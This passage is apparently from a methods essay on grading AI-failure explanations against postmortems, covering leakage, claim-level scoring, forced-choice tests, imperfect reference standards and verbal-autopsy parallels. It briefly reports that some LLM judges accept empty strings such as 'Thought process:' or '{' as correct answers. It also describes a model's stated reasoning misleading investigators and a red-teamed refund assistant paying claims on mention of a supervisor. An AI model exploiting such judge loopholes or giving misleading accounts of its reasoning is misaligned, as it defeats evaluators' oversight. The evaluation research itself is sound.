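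The evaluator then removes the cause from everything the explainer will read. In one of the truck failures, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off. The person who reported the failure had seen the truck speeding and blamed the speed control. A single agent that read this theory followed it in all three of its guesses and missed the fault. Seegers and colleagues' own system, which uses several agents and shows the theory to only one of them, found the fault but ranked the right explanation third.

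The evaluator has to remove the reporter's theory but keep the observation behind it. If the rewritten report had left out the excess speed, the agent that found the fault would have had nothing to trace. Reporters' theories can also help with diagnosis: in another truck failure, only the agent that had seen the theory found the fault. Engineers who want a diagnosis should therefore pass such theories on, but in a test the theories are leakage, because an explainer could score well by repeating them.

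Later work on the fault can also reveal the cause. Seegers and colleagues gave the explainer the trucks' code from just before the repair, with some of its earlier history but none of the later history. For the refund assistant, the evaluator would supply the old support chats with the notes still in the wrong place, but not the corrected export script or the engineers' messages about it.

A published postmortem may also be in a model's training data, so unpublished records are the safest. If none are available, the evaluator can use records newer than the training data and block the explainer's access to the web. The evaluator can also give the model only the incident's title and date and ask for the cause. If the model names a detail that the title doesn't reveal, the evaluator should drop the incident. This check catches only obvious cases, since a model may recall a report only when given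 a fuller description.

Before anyone opens the record, the evaluator freezes the explanation by saving a dated copy that nobody may change. Otherwise, someone who had read the postmortem might rerun the explainer until an answer fitted, perhaps without meaning to. The evaluator should also fix the number of guesses and the scoring rules in advance. Seegers and colleagues settled their analysis plan before rating began.

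### Comparing claim by claim

The evaluator next splits both texts into separate claims and sorts them by level. Judges compare the claims at each level and label each pair a match, a partial match, a contradiction or a silence, meaning that one text doesn't address the point. Suppose the explanation is that the refund assistant paid because a customer mentioned a supervisor, and that it learned to do this from training that rewarded deference to authority. The claim about the trigger matches the red team's log, but the claim about the origin contradicts the postmortem, and a single grade for the whole explanation would hide that difference.

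The truck study used one scale from 1 to 5 for the defect and its mechanism together. A 5 meant that an engineer who followed the explanation would write the actual repair, and a 4 meant that the engineer's repair would at least be in the right place. A 3 meant that the explanation named a real contributing factor or the right subsystem. The researchers separately checked whether the explanation pointed to the code that engineers had changed. Three explanations named a correct file or module, but their mechanisms were wrong, so neither expert gave any of them a 4. Both experts accepted another explanation even though no location matched the repair, which had changed 17 files. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* therefore scores the location and type of a fault separately, and counts a diagnosis as fully correct only if both are right.

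The scorer leaves out claims that the record doesn't address, but a cause that appears only in the record shows that the explanation is incomplete. Sizov, Öztürk and Bach (2016), in *Evaluation of Explanations Extracted from Textual Reports*, proposed a way to measure completeness. Their software reads accident reports by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. It finds causal statements by looking for phrases such as "because of" and joins them into chains that lead from the description of the accident to the investigators' conclusions. The score, which they call competence, is

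competence = conclusions that a chain reaches / all conclusions in the report.

A report scores 0.75 if the chains reach three of its four conclusions. A draft of *Finding Explanations in Textual Reports* (2016) gives average scores of 0.55 for 885 aviation reports, 0.53 for 378 marine reports and 0.64 for 275 rail reports. The scores are probably low in large part because the software misses or misreads causal statements. In 18 hand-annotated reports, it found only 52% of the causal statements, and 64% of what it extracted was correct.

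Counting each conclusion separately makes sense because an explainer that names one cause out of four hasn't fully explained the accident. But the competence score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The software takes its explanation from the same report that supplies the conclusions, and a program that linked every statement to every other would get the maximum score of 1, so a scorer who rewards completeness also has to penalise false claims.

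### Judges and experiments

The judges shouldn't know which explainer wrote which text, since they may expect more from a famous model. In the truck study, two engineers from the team that wrote the driving software read the explanations in shuffled order, without seeing how the system had ranked them or which agents had contributed.

The two engineers still disagreed a good deal. The first accepted at least one of the top three explanations, with a score of 4 or 5, in nine of the 12 cases, and the second in only four, so the system's success rate was 75% by the first engineer's scores and 33% by the second's. The engineers gave identical scores to 31% of the explanations, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.33. Much of the difference was in strictness, because the second engineer accepted nothing that the first had rejected.

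An evaluator comparing two explainers can reduce this problem by having the same people judge both, because a strict judge will then lower both scores. It is harder to say how good a single explainer is, so a report of its success rate should give each judge's figure as well as the average.

When the explanation and the record contradict each other, an experiment may show which is right. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments on multi-agent systems. A program guesses which step ruined a run, edits the plan or an instruction at that step, and reruns the rest three times. If at least two reruns succeed, the guess counts as validated. If the agents follow the new instruction in at least two reruns but make little or no further progress, it counts as refuted. For example, one guess was that an agent looking up a train's arrival time had failed to find a data file.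 The agent had already opened the file, and an instruction to open it didn't help.

Across three sets of tasks, 29% to 67% of these tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't follow the edited instruction. One agent had to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for it. When a test is inconclusive, a scorer should report the contradiction as unresolved instead of counting it against the explainer.

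Three reruns are also very few. If an agent would succeed in 30% of reruns anyway, there is a 22% chance that at least two of the three will succeed after a useless edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method, in which the agent redoes the suspected step and the researcher measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. With enough reruns, this makes it easier to distinguish a real effect from luck.

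Even a clear result may support both the explanation and the record. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed run. Suppose the explanation cites the refund assistant's lookup tool and the record cites the sentence about the supervisor. If repairing the tool and removing the sentence each stop the bad payment, both are causes, and the judges should change "contradiction" to "partial match".

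### Word overlap and similarity scores

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use software to compare explanations with a reference. The simplest methods count shared words. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) compared automatic measures with people's ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Measures based on embeddings, the numbers that a language model uses to represent words, matched people's ratings better than measures of word overlap such as BLEU and ROUGE.

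Better agreement doesn't make similarity scores good enough for judging causes. "Supervisors' notes ended up in customers' messages" and "customers' messages ended up in supervisors' notes" contain the same words but describe different faults, and an embedding measure would probably rate them as very similar too. The cloud benchmark by Tran and colleagues showed that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause. Such scores may help to find likely matches in a large collection, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether an explanation is correct.

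### Shared categories and the MIT pilot

Another approach is to label both the explanation and the record from the same list of causes, then compare the labels. This avoids the problem of differences in wording, provided that people or models can assign the labels consistently.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot test of this kind of labelling. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents by the severity of the harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the causes, the broad type of risk and a narrower subtype. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed ones.

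The two reviewers' first answers often differed. MIT measured their agreement on severity and risk level with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which MIT calls "fair", and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which counts as "moderate". Several models did at least as well on severity, but four of the eight had negative scores on the EU risk level, meaning they agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. On causes, all eight models exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers.

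The MIT categories for causes are too broad to separate similar faults, so the result for causes is less encouraging for an answer key than it sounds. The categories cover things like the stage of an AI system's life at which the harm arose and whether it was intentional. All three faults behind the 2026 decline in Claude Code would probably get the same labels, since each arose after the models' release and nobody meant to do harm.

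The comparison with people also favours the models. The human baseline measures how well two reviewers agreed before they talked to each other, while the models are scored against the labels those reviewers had discussed and corrected. A model could therefore beat the baseline without being more reliable than either reviewer. It would be fairer to compare the models with a third reviewer who works alone and is scored against the same agreed labels.

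To improve the results on risk level, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the reviewers, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline in every category. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had inspired them. With only ten incidents, changing one label moves some scores by 10 percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some incidents for checking.

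The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer when it classified the same incident three times. The average was 94% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Haiku 4.5. An evaluator who uses a model as a judge should run this simple test first, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare an explanation with the record and decide whether they match. This works well when the record is specific. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model compared reports of security flaws with evidence about known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students, who could not see the model's decisions, checked 50 of the reports and agreed with each other on all of them. The model's decisions were the same as theirs on 48, and on the other two it had rejected a real match. A check of every match the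 model accepted across the whole study found one mistake.

A vulnerability record usually identifies a specific weakness in the code, so a match is fairly easy to recognise. Judging whether an explanation gives the right reason is harder. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found good agreement between models and 12 human participants on whether explanations of software failures met causal and practical criteria, and weaker agreement on whether they were brief enough, but it covered only 24 explanations. In the truck study, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in five of the 12 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in nine, so the two models differed almost as much as the two engineers.

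Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations it was judging. It accepted them in the same nine cases as the more lenient engineer, so its verdicts don't prove that it favoured its own work. But its individual scores matched that engineer's only 28% of the time. An evaluator would do better to use a judge from another developer.

Some model judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave models the correct answer to a problem and asked whether a response agreed with it. Some models accepted responses such as "Thought process:", with error rates as high as 80%. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges on 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted a single opening bracket, "{", as correct on 63% of the problems, while another almost never accepted any such string. The judge that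 accepted the bracket was about 98% accurate on ordinary answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

Judges can also be too strict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked answers to physics questions with and without the official solution. Seeing the solution removed 85% of the cases in which they gave credit for wrong answers. But the number of correct answers that all the models marked as worthless rose from nine to 12, possibly because the solution made them less willing to accept other wordings. A judge that reads a postmortem could reject a correct explanation in the same way, so a person should review samples of both its rejections and its matches.

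Evaluators can look for these faults by mixing in some false explanations. A few should be empty or say only that "a problem in the system reduced quality". Others should be real explanations of different incidents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used swaps like these to test a model that matched reviewers' complaints to known errors in texts. When the researchers paired each complaint with an error from another text, the model wrongly accepted none of 298 pairs in one dataset and 3 of 300 in another.

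That is a very good result, but it may be easy to tell that a complaint about one text doesn't match an error in another because the texts cover different subjects. A harder test would swap explanations between incidents that look alike.

### Picking the right record out of ten

In a forced-choice test, a judge reads one explanation and ten records, then picks the record whose cause best fits the explanation. Only one record describes the failure the explainer studied. The other nine are decoys with similar symptoms but different causes. For the refund assistant, all ten would describe an assistant that had paid claims it should have refused. The cause might be the export in one record, an out-of-date list of rules in another and a broken fraud check in a third.

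If the explanation contains no useful information about the cause, the judge will be right one time in ten. Over 20 incidents, one would expect two correct choices. Suppose the judge makes nine. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is

*P*(*X* ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 9 to 20,

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* incidents out of 20. This comes to about 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for the result, as long as the incidents are separate ones and not 20 reports of the same outage.

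The success rate of nine out of 20, or 45%, is not the share of explanations that are right, because some of the nine were probably lucky guesses. If the judge recognises the true record in a fraction *s* of cases and guesses in the rest, the expected success rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/10. Setting this equal to 0.45 gives *s* ≈ 0.39. With only 20 incidents, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

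The fairness of the test depends on the decoys. Suppose the explainer only repeats the complaint, writing that "the assistant issued refunds to people who were not entitled to them". If the decoys are about late emails, rude chatbots and Thai characters in English answers, any judge will pick the refund record. The explainer could score 20 out of 20 this way without knowing the cause of any failure, even though the odds of getting that score by chance are 1 in 10²⁰.

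Smaller clues, such as a product name, date or version number, might also identify the record, so the evaluator should remove them from all the texts unless they are part of the cause. To find out how much the remaining clues help, the evaluator can show other judges the original complaint in place of the explanation. If they pick the true record in six of the 20 cases, the baseline is 30% rather than 10%. Nine or more correct choices would then happen by luck about 11% of the time, so getting nine right would be weak evidence that the explanation added anything.

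Nine suitable decoys may be hard to find, since few companies publish detailed postmortems about AI. The evaluator could write some, perhaps using causes that investigators ruled out. Judges might then recognise the real record by its style, so one person should rewrite all ten in the same format and at about the same length.

A forced choice also can't show that an explanation is correct, because a wrong explanation may still be closer to the true record than to any decoy. The forced choice is a good test of whether an explanation is specific, and it works best alongside the comparison of individual claims.

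### Three explanations of one decline

The 2026 decline in Claude Code shows how the scoring would work. Anthropic traced it to a lower setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction that limited the length of its messages. Suppose three explainers receive users' complaints and session logs but not the postmortem, and give these invented answers:

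- **Vague:** "Recent changes to the software around the model interfered with its reasoning."
- **One true cause:** "When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once deleted it at every turn."
- **False cause:** "Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users, and this made the model reason less."

The judges don't score the symptoms, because the complaints had already described them. The table gives the remaining claims.

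| Explanation | Claim | Level | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Changes to the surrounding software were responsible | Origin | Partial match, since it names no change |
| Vague | The changes interfered with reasoning | Mechanism | Partial match, since it doesn't say how |
| One true cause | The fault began when a user resumed a session after an hour | Trigger | Match |
| One true cause | Claude lost its earlier reasoning at every turn | Mechanism | Match |
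| One true cause | A change meant to delete the reasoning once kept doing so | Origin | Match |
| False cause | The model reasoned less | Mechanism | Partial match with the lower effort setting |
| False cause | Hiding the reasoning was responsible | Origin | Contradiction |

The vague explanation has some value because it correctly places the fault in the software and not in the model itself, which some users had doubted. But it wouldn't help an engineer work out which of dozens of recent changes caused the fault.

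Results would vary greatly with how strictly a scorer matches explanations to Anthropic's three causes. A loose scorer might ask whether each explanation is compatible with them, while a strict scorer would ask whether it identifies the change well enough for an engineer to find it.

| Explanation | Causes credited by a loose scorer | Causes credited by a strict scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
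| One true cause | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| False cause | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Under loose matching, the vague explanation wins easily, and the false one ties with the true one because "reasoned less" resembles the lower effort setting. If each partial match earned half a point, the vague explanation would still get 1.5 points for partly matching all three causes, while the explainer that found a real bug would get 1. The scorer can prevent this by crediting each claim only once, however many causes it fits.

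Loose scoring has reversed the ranking of two models. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models noticed when a text relied on a clause that was no longer in force. When any complaint about a faulty text counted as a success, Gemma caught 76% of the faults and a Qwen model 62%. When the complaint had to name the right clause and give the right reason, Gemma scored 24% and Qwen 33%. Almost all the complaints had named the right clause, so the lower scores were due to the reasons given.

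Strict scoring is harder to do well. In the same study, a human annotator checked 50 of the automatic scorer's decisions under the strict rule and agreed with 35 (70%), short of the researchers' 95% target. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had the wrong clause or the wrong reason. Judges of incident explanations would need worked examples of such borderline cases before they start.

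A forced choice would also expose the vague explanation. If all ten records described software changes that made a coding assistant less capable, the vague explanation would fit them all about equally well, and judges would have to guess. The explanation about resumed sessions would lead them to the right record. But the false explanation might lead them to the record about reasoning effort, so they could pick a true record based on a wrong cause. The claim-by-claim comparison catches this error.

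The explainer that found the deletion bug missed the other two causes, so its answer didn't fully explain the whole decline. But the bug was enough to explain a session that a user resumed on April 8, because Anthropic had already restored the higher effort setting and hadn't yet added the word limits. A test based on individual sessions would therefore be fairer than one based on the whole six weeks, if the dates in the postmortem are right.

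Whether the record contradicts the false explanation depends on which documents it includes. Anthropic's postmortem mentions a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, but only as something that made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A member of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, explicitly denied the claim there. He wrote that a setting that hides the model's reasoning affects only what users see, not how much the model thinks. A scorer who used only the postmortem might label the claim a silence, while one who included the post would label it a contradiction. The evaluator should therefore decide which documents to include before reading the explanations.

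Both documents also come from Anthropic, so the denial isn't independent of the company. Someone with access to the setting could test the denial by running the same tasks at the same effort level, with the reasoning hidden and with it visible, and counting the reasoning tokens. If the model consistently used fewer when the reasoning was hidden, the explainer should get credit and the record would need correcting.

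## How much do errors in the records distort the score?

Even a fair comparison with a record measures only how often the explainer agrees with that record, which may be wrong. If errors in the record are independent of the explainer's errors, they lower every score, and an evaluator can correct for them. Shared errors raise the score and can put a worse explainer ahead of a better one.

### When the errors are independent

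Suppose each failure has one of *K* possible causes. The explainer gives the right cause with probability *a*, and the record gives it with probability *r*. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the *K* − 1 wrong causes, regardless of which cause the other gives.

They can agree in two ways. Both are right with probability *ar*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), and they then name the same wrong cause one time in *K* − 1. The expected agreement is therefore

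*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1).

With *a* = 0.8, *r* = 0.7 and *K* = 5, this gives 0.56 + 0.015 = 0.575, so an explainer that is right 80% of the time would score only 57.5%. A perfect explainer would score 70%, because it would disagree with the record whenever the record was wrong.

Despite these errors, the more accurate explainer still scores higher, as long as the records are more accurate than guessing. An explainer with an accuracy of 60% would score 45%, so the gap between the two explainers would shrink from 20 points to 12.5.

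To recover the explainer's accuracy, the evaluator can turn the formula round:

*a* = (*m* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*), where *b* = (1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1).

Here *b* is the score of an explainer that is always wrong. In the example, *b* is 0.075, and (0.575 − 0.075)/(0.7 − 0.075) gives back 0.8.

The estimate of the explainer's accuracy depends far more on the assumed accuracy of the records than on the assumed number of causes. With the same 57.5% agreement, assuming ten causes instead of five would give an estimate of 81%. Assuming five causes and records that were right 80% of the time would give 70%, while assuming the records were right 60% of the time would give 95%.

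So the evaluator needs a good estimate of *r* and can't get it from the scores. One way to get it is to reinvestigate a random sample of the incidents with a stronger method, such as rerunning them with the supposed cause removed. If the true rate is 70%, about 80 such investigations would estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which still leaves the uncertainty shown in the previous paragraph.

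The evaluator also has to know that the errors are independent. Under the formula's assumptions, no explainer can be expected to agree with the records more often than the records are right, so a higher rate of agreement is a warning sign that the errors may not be independent.

### When both make the same mistake

Suppose that in 30 of 100 incidents, the model's stated reasoning points to the wrong cause and the investigators believed it every time, as Anthropic did at first with its July incidents. Suppose also that one explainer repeats the stated reasoning and another always identifies the true cause.

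| Explainer | Right about the cause | Agrees with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the model's reasoning | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Perfect | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The scores reverse the true ranking. If the evaluator knew the records were right only 70% of the time, the formula would give the first explainer an accuracy of 148%, an impossible value that would reveal the problem. An evaluator who took the records as ground truth would not notice anything wrong.

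This can happen even if the misleading reasoning doesn't fool the investigators every time. Suppose they believe it in *x* of the 30 incidents and find the true cause in the rest. The explainer that repeats the reasoning then agrees with 70 + *x* records, and the perfect one agrees with 100 − *x*. They tie at *x* = 15, so the worse explainer scores higher when the investigators believe the misleading reasoning in more than half of the 30 incidents.

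As a precaution, the evaluator can score a dummy explainer that only copies the model's stated reason. If the dummy does better than tools that use other evidence, the investigators may have relied on the stated reason too. The stated reason may also be right, so the evaluator should look separately at the incidents where someone tested the cause with an experiment.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes a simulation of the same problem with medical tests. In the simulation, an imperfect reference usually caused fairly little bias in the difference between two tests' accuracy. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. This could easily happen when an evaluator compares a tool that reads the chain of thought with one that reads activations.

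Dentistry has a real example. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the answer key either was a person's reading of the same image the software had read or was not clearly described. In one study of human remains, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the inflammation that tissue samples confirmed. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the dentist and the software will both miss it, and the software will be scored as correct because it agrees with the dentist.

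One commercial software product found 92.3% of the lesions that people had marked on the same images. It found only 47.9% of the lesions identified on a three-dimensional scan by people who didn't know the software's answers. The patients and the version of the software may also have differed, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

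In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed a way to estimate the accuracy of two diagnostic tests when neither is a reliable reference. It requires results from two groups with different rates of the disease.

For incident records, the "disease" could be a fault in the training data, and the two "tests" the explainer and the record, which each answer yes or no. Suppose such faults cause 60% of the failures at companies that train their own models and 20% at companies that buy one. The explainer's sensitivity, the share of these faults that it finds, is 80%, and the record's is 70%. Each has a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly answers no for 90% of the other failures. The evaluator knows none of this and sees only the answers:

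| Answers | Companies that train models | Companies that buy them |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 34% | 12% |
| Only the explainer says yes | 18% | 12% |
| Only the record says yes | 12% | 10% |
| Both say no | 36% | 66% |

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation behind the first row. If *p* is the share of cases with the disease, the probability that both tests are positive is

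*Se*₁*Se*₂*p* + (1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)(1 − *p*),

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. For the first group, this is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34.

Each column gives three independent numbers, since the fourth percentage follows from the others. The two columns together give six numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of training-data faults in each group. The evaluator can therefore solve for all six, after discarding a mirror-image solution in which both tests do worse than chance. A single group would give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* used three groups of people tested for COVID-19, which gave nine numbers for seven unknowns.

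The method assumes that the disease is more common in one group than in the other, that each test is equally accurate in both groups, and that the tests are conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that conditional independence means one test's result doesn't help you predict the other's if you already know whether the animal is infected.

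The second assumption could easily fail for incident records, because some companies investigate more carefully than others. The third fails when the explainer and the investigators make the same errors. If both believed the model's stated reasoning, for example, every answer would fall under "both say yes" or "both say no", and the method would estimate that both were perfect.

Researchers can allow for shared errors by adding terms for them to the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for two tests that measure the same biological process. But with two tests and two groups, adding one term for sensitivity and one for specificity makes eight unknowns, with still only six numbers to estimate them from. The evaluator then needs outside information about how strongly the errors are related, which again means investigating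 some incidents independently.

### Expert panels and incorporation bias

Doctors also use panels of experts to decide who has a disease when no single test can settle it. The panel considers everything known about each patient, and researchers treat its verdict as the reference. Researchers can find it hard to decide whether to show the panel the result of the test they are evaluating.

The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of two kinds of scan, describes this dilemma. Panel members who see the scans may rely on them, which will make the scans look more accurate than they are, but panel members who don't see them may misdiagnose some patients. The panel could compromise by giving one verdict before seeing the scans and another afterward, but METRIC's researchers considered this impractical for so large a trial. Collecting two verdicts would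 be easier with 50 incidents, and the evaluator could use the first as the answer key.

Incorporation bias arises when the tested method helps to produce the reference. Suppose the explainer would normally agree with the panel 57.5% of the time, but the panel adopts the explainer's answer without question in a fifth of cases. Agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 66%, although the explainer hasn't improved.

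Medical studies often judge a test against a reference that depends on that same test. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies that evaluated a blood test for infection in newborns, usually alongside an older test. In 10 of them, the older test was also part of the reference. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies of a traditional Chinese practice in which the appearance of the tongue may itself help define the syndrome it is supposed to detect. It warns that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence". Likewise, if a postmortem's authors used the explainer, no statistical adjustment can make the postmortem an independent test of it.

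Panels can also introduce errors by expressing more certainty than they have. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, point out that researchers typically make panels choose between yes and no, which can bias the estimate of a test's accuracy. A panel that thinks a training-data fault is 60% likely and a broken tool 40% likely should record both figures. A scorer could then give 0.4 of a point, instead of none, to an explainer that blamed the tool.

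### Causes of death from family interviews

The closest parallel to grading explainers against incident records is the validation of verbal autopsies. In poorer countries, most people die at home and no doctor records the cause. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks the family about the symptoms, and a physician or a computer program works out the likely cause of death from the answers. For more than 30 years, researchers have tried to measure how often these conclusions are right.

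Many early studies compared verbal autopsies with hospital records. In *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2011) objected that the records were often so poor that this amounted to comparing two imperfect methods. Their consortium set out to build a better set of reference diagnoses at six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania.

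A committee of physicians wrote down what evidence each cause required. For example, a child's death counted as pneumonia at the highest level only if an X-ray showed specific signs in the lungs and the child had at least two symptoms from a list, such as very rapid breathing. Staff then searched hospital records for deaths that met the criteria. Generally, fewer than a third of deaths did, even in the most sophisticated hospitals. Interviewers who didn't know the diagnosis visited the families. The consortium ended up with 12,542 deaths.

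The researchers also had to keep the mix of causes from determining which method scored best. Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment*, simulated two methods that were identical except that one was better at recognising one of three causes. They ran both on 500 sets of deaths with different mixes of causes. Depending on the cause, the worse method gave the closer estimate of that cause's share of deaths in 32% to 49% of the sets. The consortium therefore split its real data 500 times into deaths for training the programs and deaths for testing them, and varied the mix of causes in each test set.

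Their measure of success for individual deaths is chance-corrected concordance. For cause *j*, with *N* possible causes, it is

*CCC*ⱼ = (*TP*ⱼ/(*TP*ⱼ + *FN*ⱼ) − 1/*N*)/(1 − 1/*N*),

where *TP* is the number of deaths from that cause that the method identifies and *FN* the number that it misses. (The original paper misprinted this formula, and Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2014), in *Correction*, fixed it.) A method that finds half the deaths from a cause scores 0.375 if there are five possible causes and 0.48 if there are 34, because finding half is harder with more causes to choose from.

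The overall score is the average of the scores for each cause, weighted equally however common each cause is. With five possible causes, an explainer that blamed every failure on a badly designed reward would score 1 for that cause and −0.25 for each of the other four. Its overall score would be 0, even if bad rewards caused most of the failures in the collection.

*Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death* (Murray, Lozano and colleagues, 2014) compared several programs with physicians who read the same interviews. The table gives their chance-corrected concordance for adults as a percentage, first using everything the family said, then leaving out what relatives knew from doctors or medical records.

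| Method | With medical information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Symptom Pattern | 54.1 | 41.4 |
| Tariff | 50.5 | 37.8 |
| Random Forest | 49.2 | 37.2 |
| Physicians | 42.2 | 29.1 |
| InterVA-4 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

Three programs beat the physicians. Murray and colleagues recommended Tariff, which adds up points for each symptom according to how strongly it indicates a given cause. InterVA-4, whose probabilities come from clinical experts rather than data, came last.

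### Hospital deaths and deaths at home

All these deaths occurred in hospitals, since only hospitals could supply the X-rays and laboratory results. But people use verbal autopsies mainly for deaths at home. Byass (2014), in *Usefulness of the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy*, found several signs that this difference could matter. He developed InterVA, so he had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check his figures against the public data.

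Families mentioned breathing problems in 66% of the interviews, although only 18% of the deaths had a respiratory cause. Byass suggests that relatives may have seen the patient receiving oxygen and remembered it as difficulty breathing. The data also included no one who died instantly in an accident, because all the accident victims had lived long enough to reach a hospital. The hospital attributed 458 women's deaths to pregnancy-related causes, but families described 90 of these women as not having been pregnant recently. A program trained on these interviews would learn to assign pregnancy-related causes of death to some women who had not been pregnant.

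He also objected that the consortium had built some of its programs from the same collection it used to test them. The training and test sets covered different people, but both came from the same hospitals and interviews, so the programs could benefit from peculiarities that deaths elsewhere would not share.

The consortium had acknowledged part of this problem in 2011. Nobody can establish the true cause of a death that no doctor saw, so no validation study can include such deaths. To approximate a death at home as closely as it could, the consortium removed the medical information the family had given, and Tariff's score fell by nearly 13 points.

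Five years later, *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies* (Jha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomised trial of 9,374 deaths, 70% of them at home, in 117 Indian villages. A computer randomly assigned each death either to two physicians or to a set of programs. Since the two groups of deaths were nearly identical, the physicians and the programs should have found each cause about equally often. The table compares this trial with the hospital study on the same measure, which is 100% when the estimated share of deaths from each cause matches the reference exactly.

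| Reference, adult deaths | Tariff | InterVA-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital diagnoses | 77% | 62.5% |
| Physicians' reading of interviews in villages | 57% | 80% |

InterVA-4 went from last place to first, while Tariff came fourth of six over all age groups. The trial also used a newer version of Tariff and a shorter list of causes, so the reference was not the only change. Still, in each study, a program that resembled the reference did well. Tariff was trained on hospital deaths, and InterVA-4 relies on experts' judgement, as the village physicians did.

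One comparison within the trial supports this explanation. Jha and colleagues ran another program, InSilicoVA, once with information from the hospital data and once with InterVA-4's expert probabilities. The expert probabilities raised its agreement with the physicians from 66% to 77% for adults but lowered it from 80% to 54% for newborns, so resembling the reference doesn't always increase agreement.

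Jha and colleagues think no gold standard exists, so they don't call their physicians one. Two physicians initially agreed on 83% of the adult deaths, but both had read the same interview. If the family had forgotten the decisive symptom, both physicians could be wrong.

*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with physicians who had read the same interviews in Sierra Leone. GPT-5 scored 0.71 and GPT-4 scored 0.61 on a version of chance-corrected concordance. But the comparison included only the 6,939 deaths, out of 11,920, on which two physicians agreed from the start, which probably made the answer key more reliable and the test easier.

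*Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger reference, in which experts examined tissue samples from children who had died in six African countries. On 862 deaths after the first month of life, GPT-4o scored 0.10, and it found 60 of the 130 deaths from malaria. The reference alone doesn't explain the drop, because the model was also different and the researchers had to write short narratives from questionnaires. The experts had also read the families' interviews, which would tend to raise agreement, so incorporation bias can't explain the low score.

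A failure that a company has investigated thoroughly is like a death in hospital because it comes with fuller logs and often with notes that engineers made as they worked. These studies suggest that an evaluator should run the explainer with and without this material, as the consortium did with the families' medical information, to estimate how well it would explain an ordinary failure.

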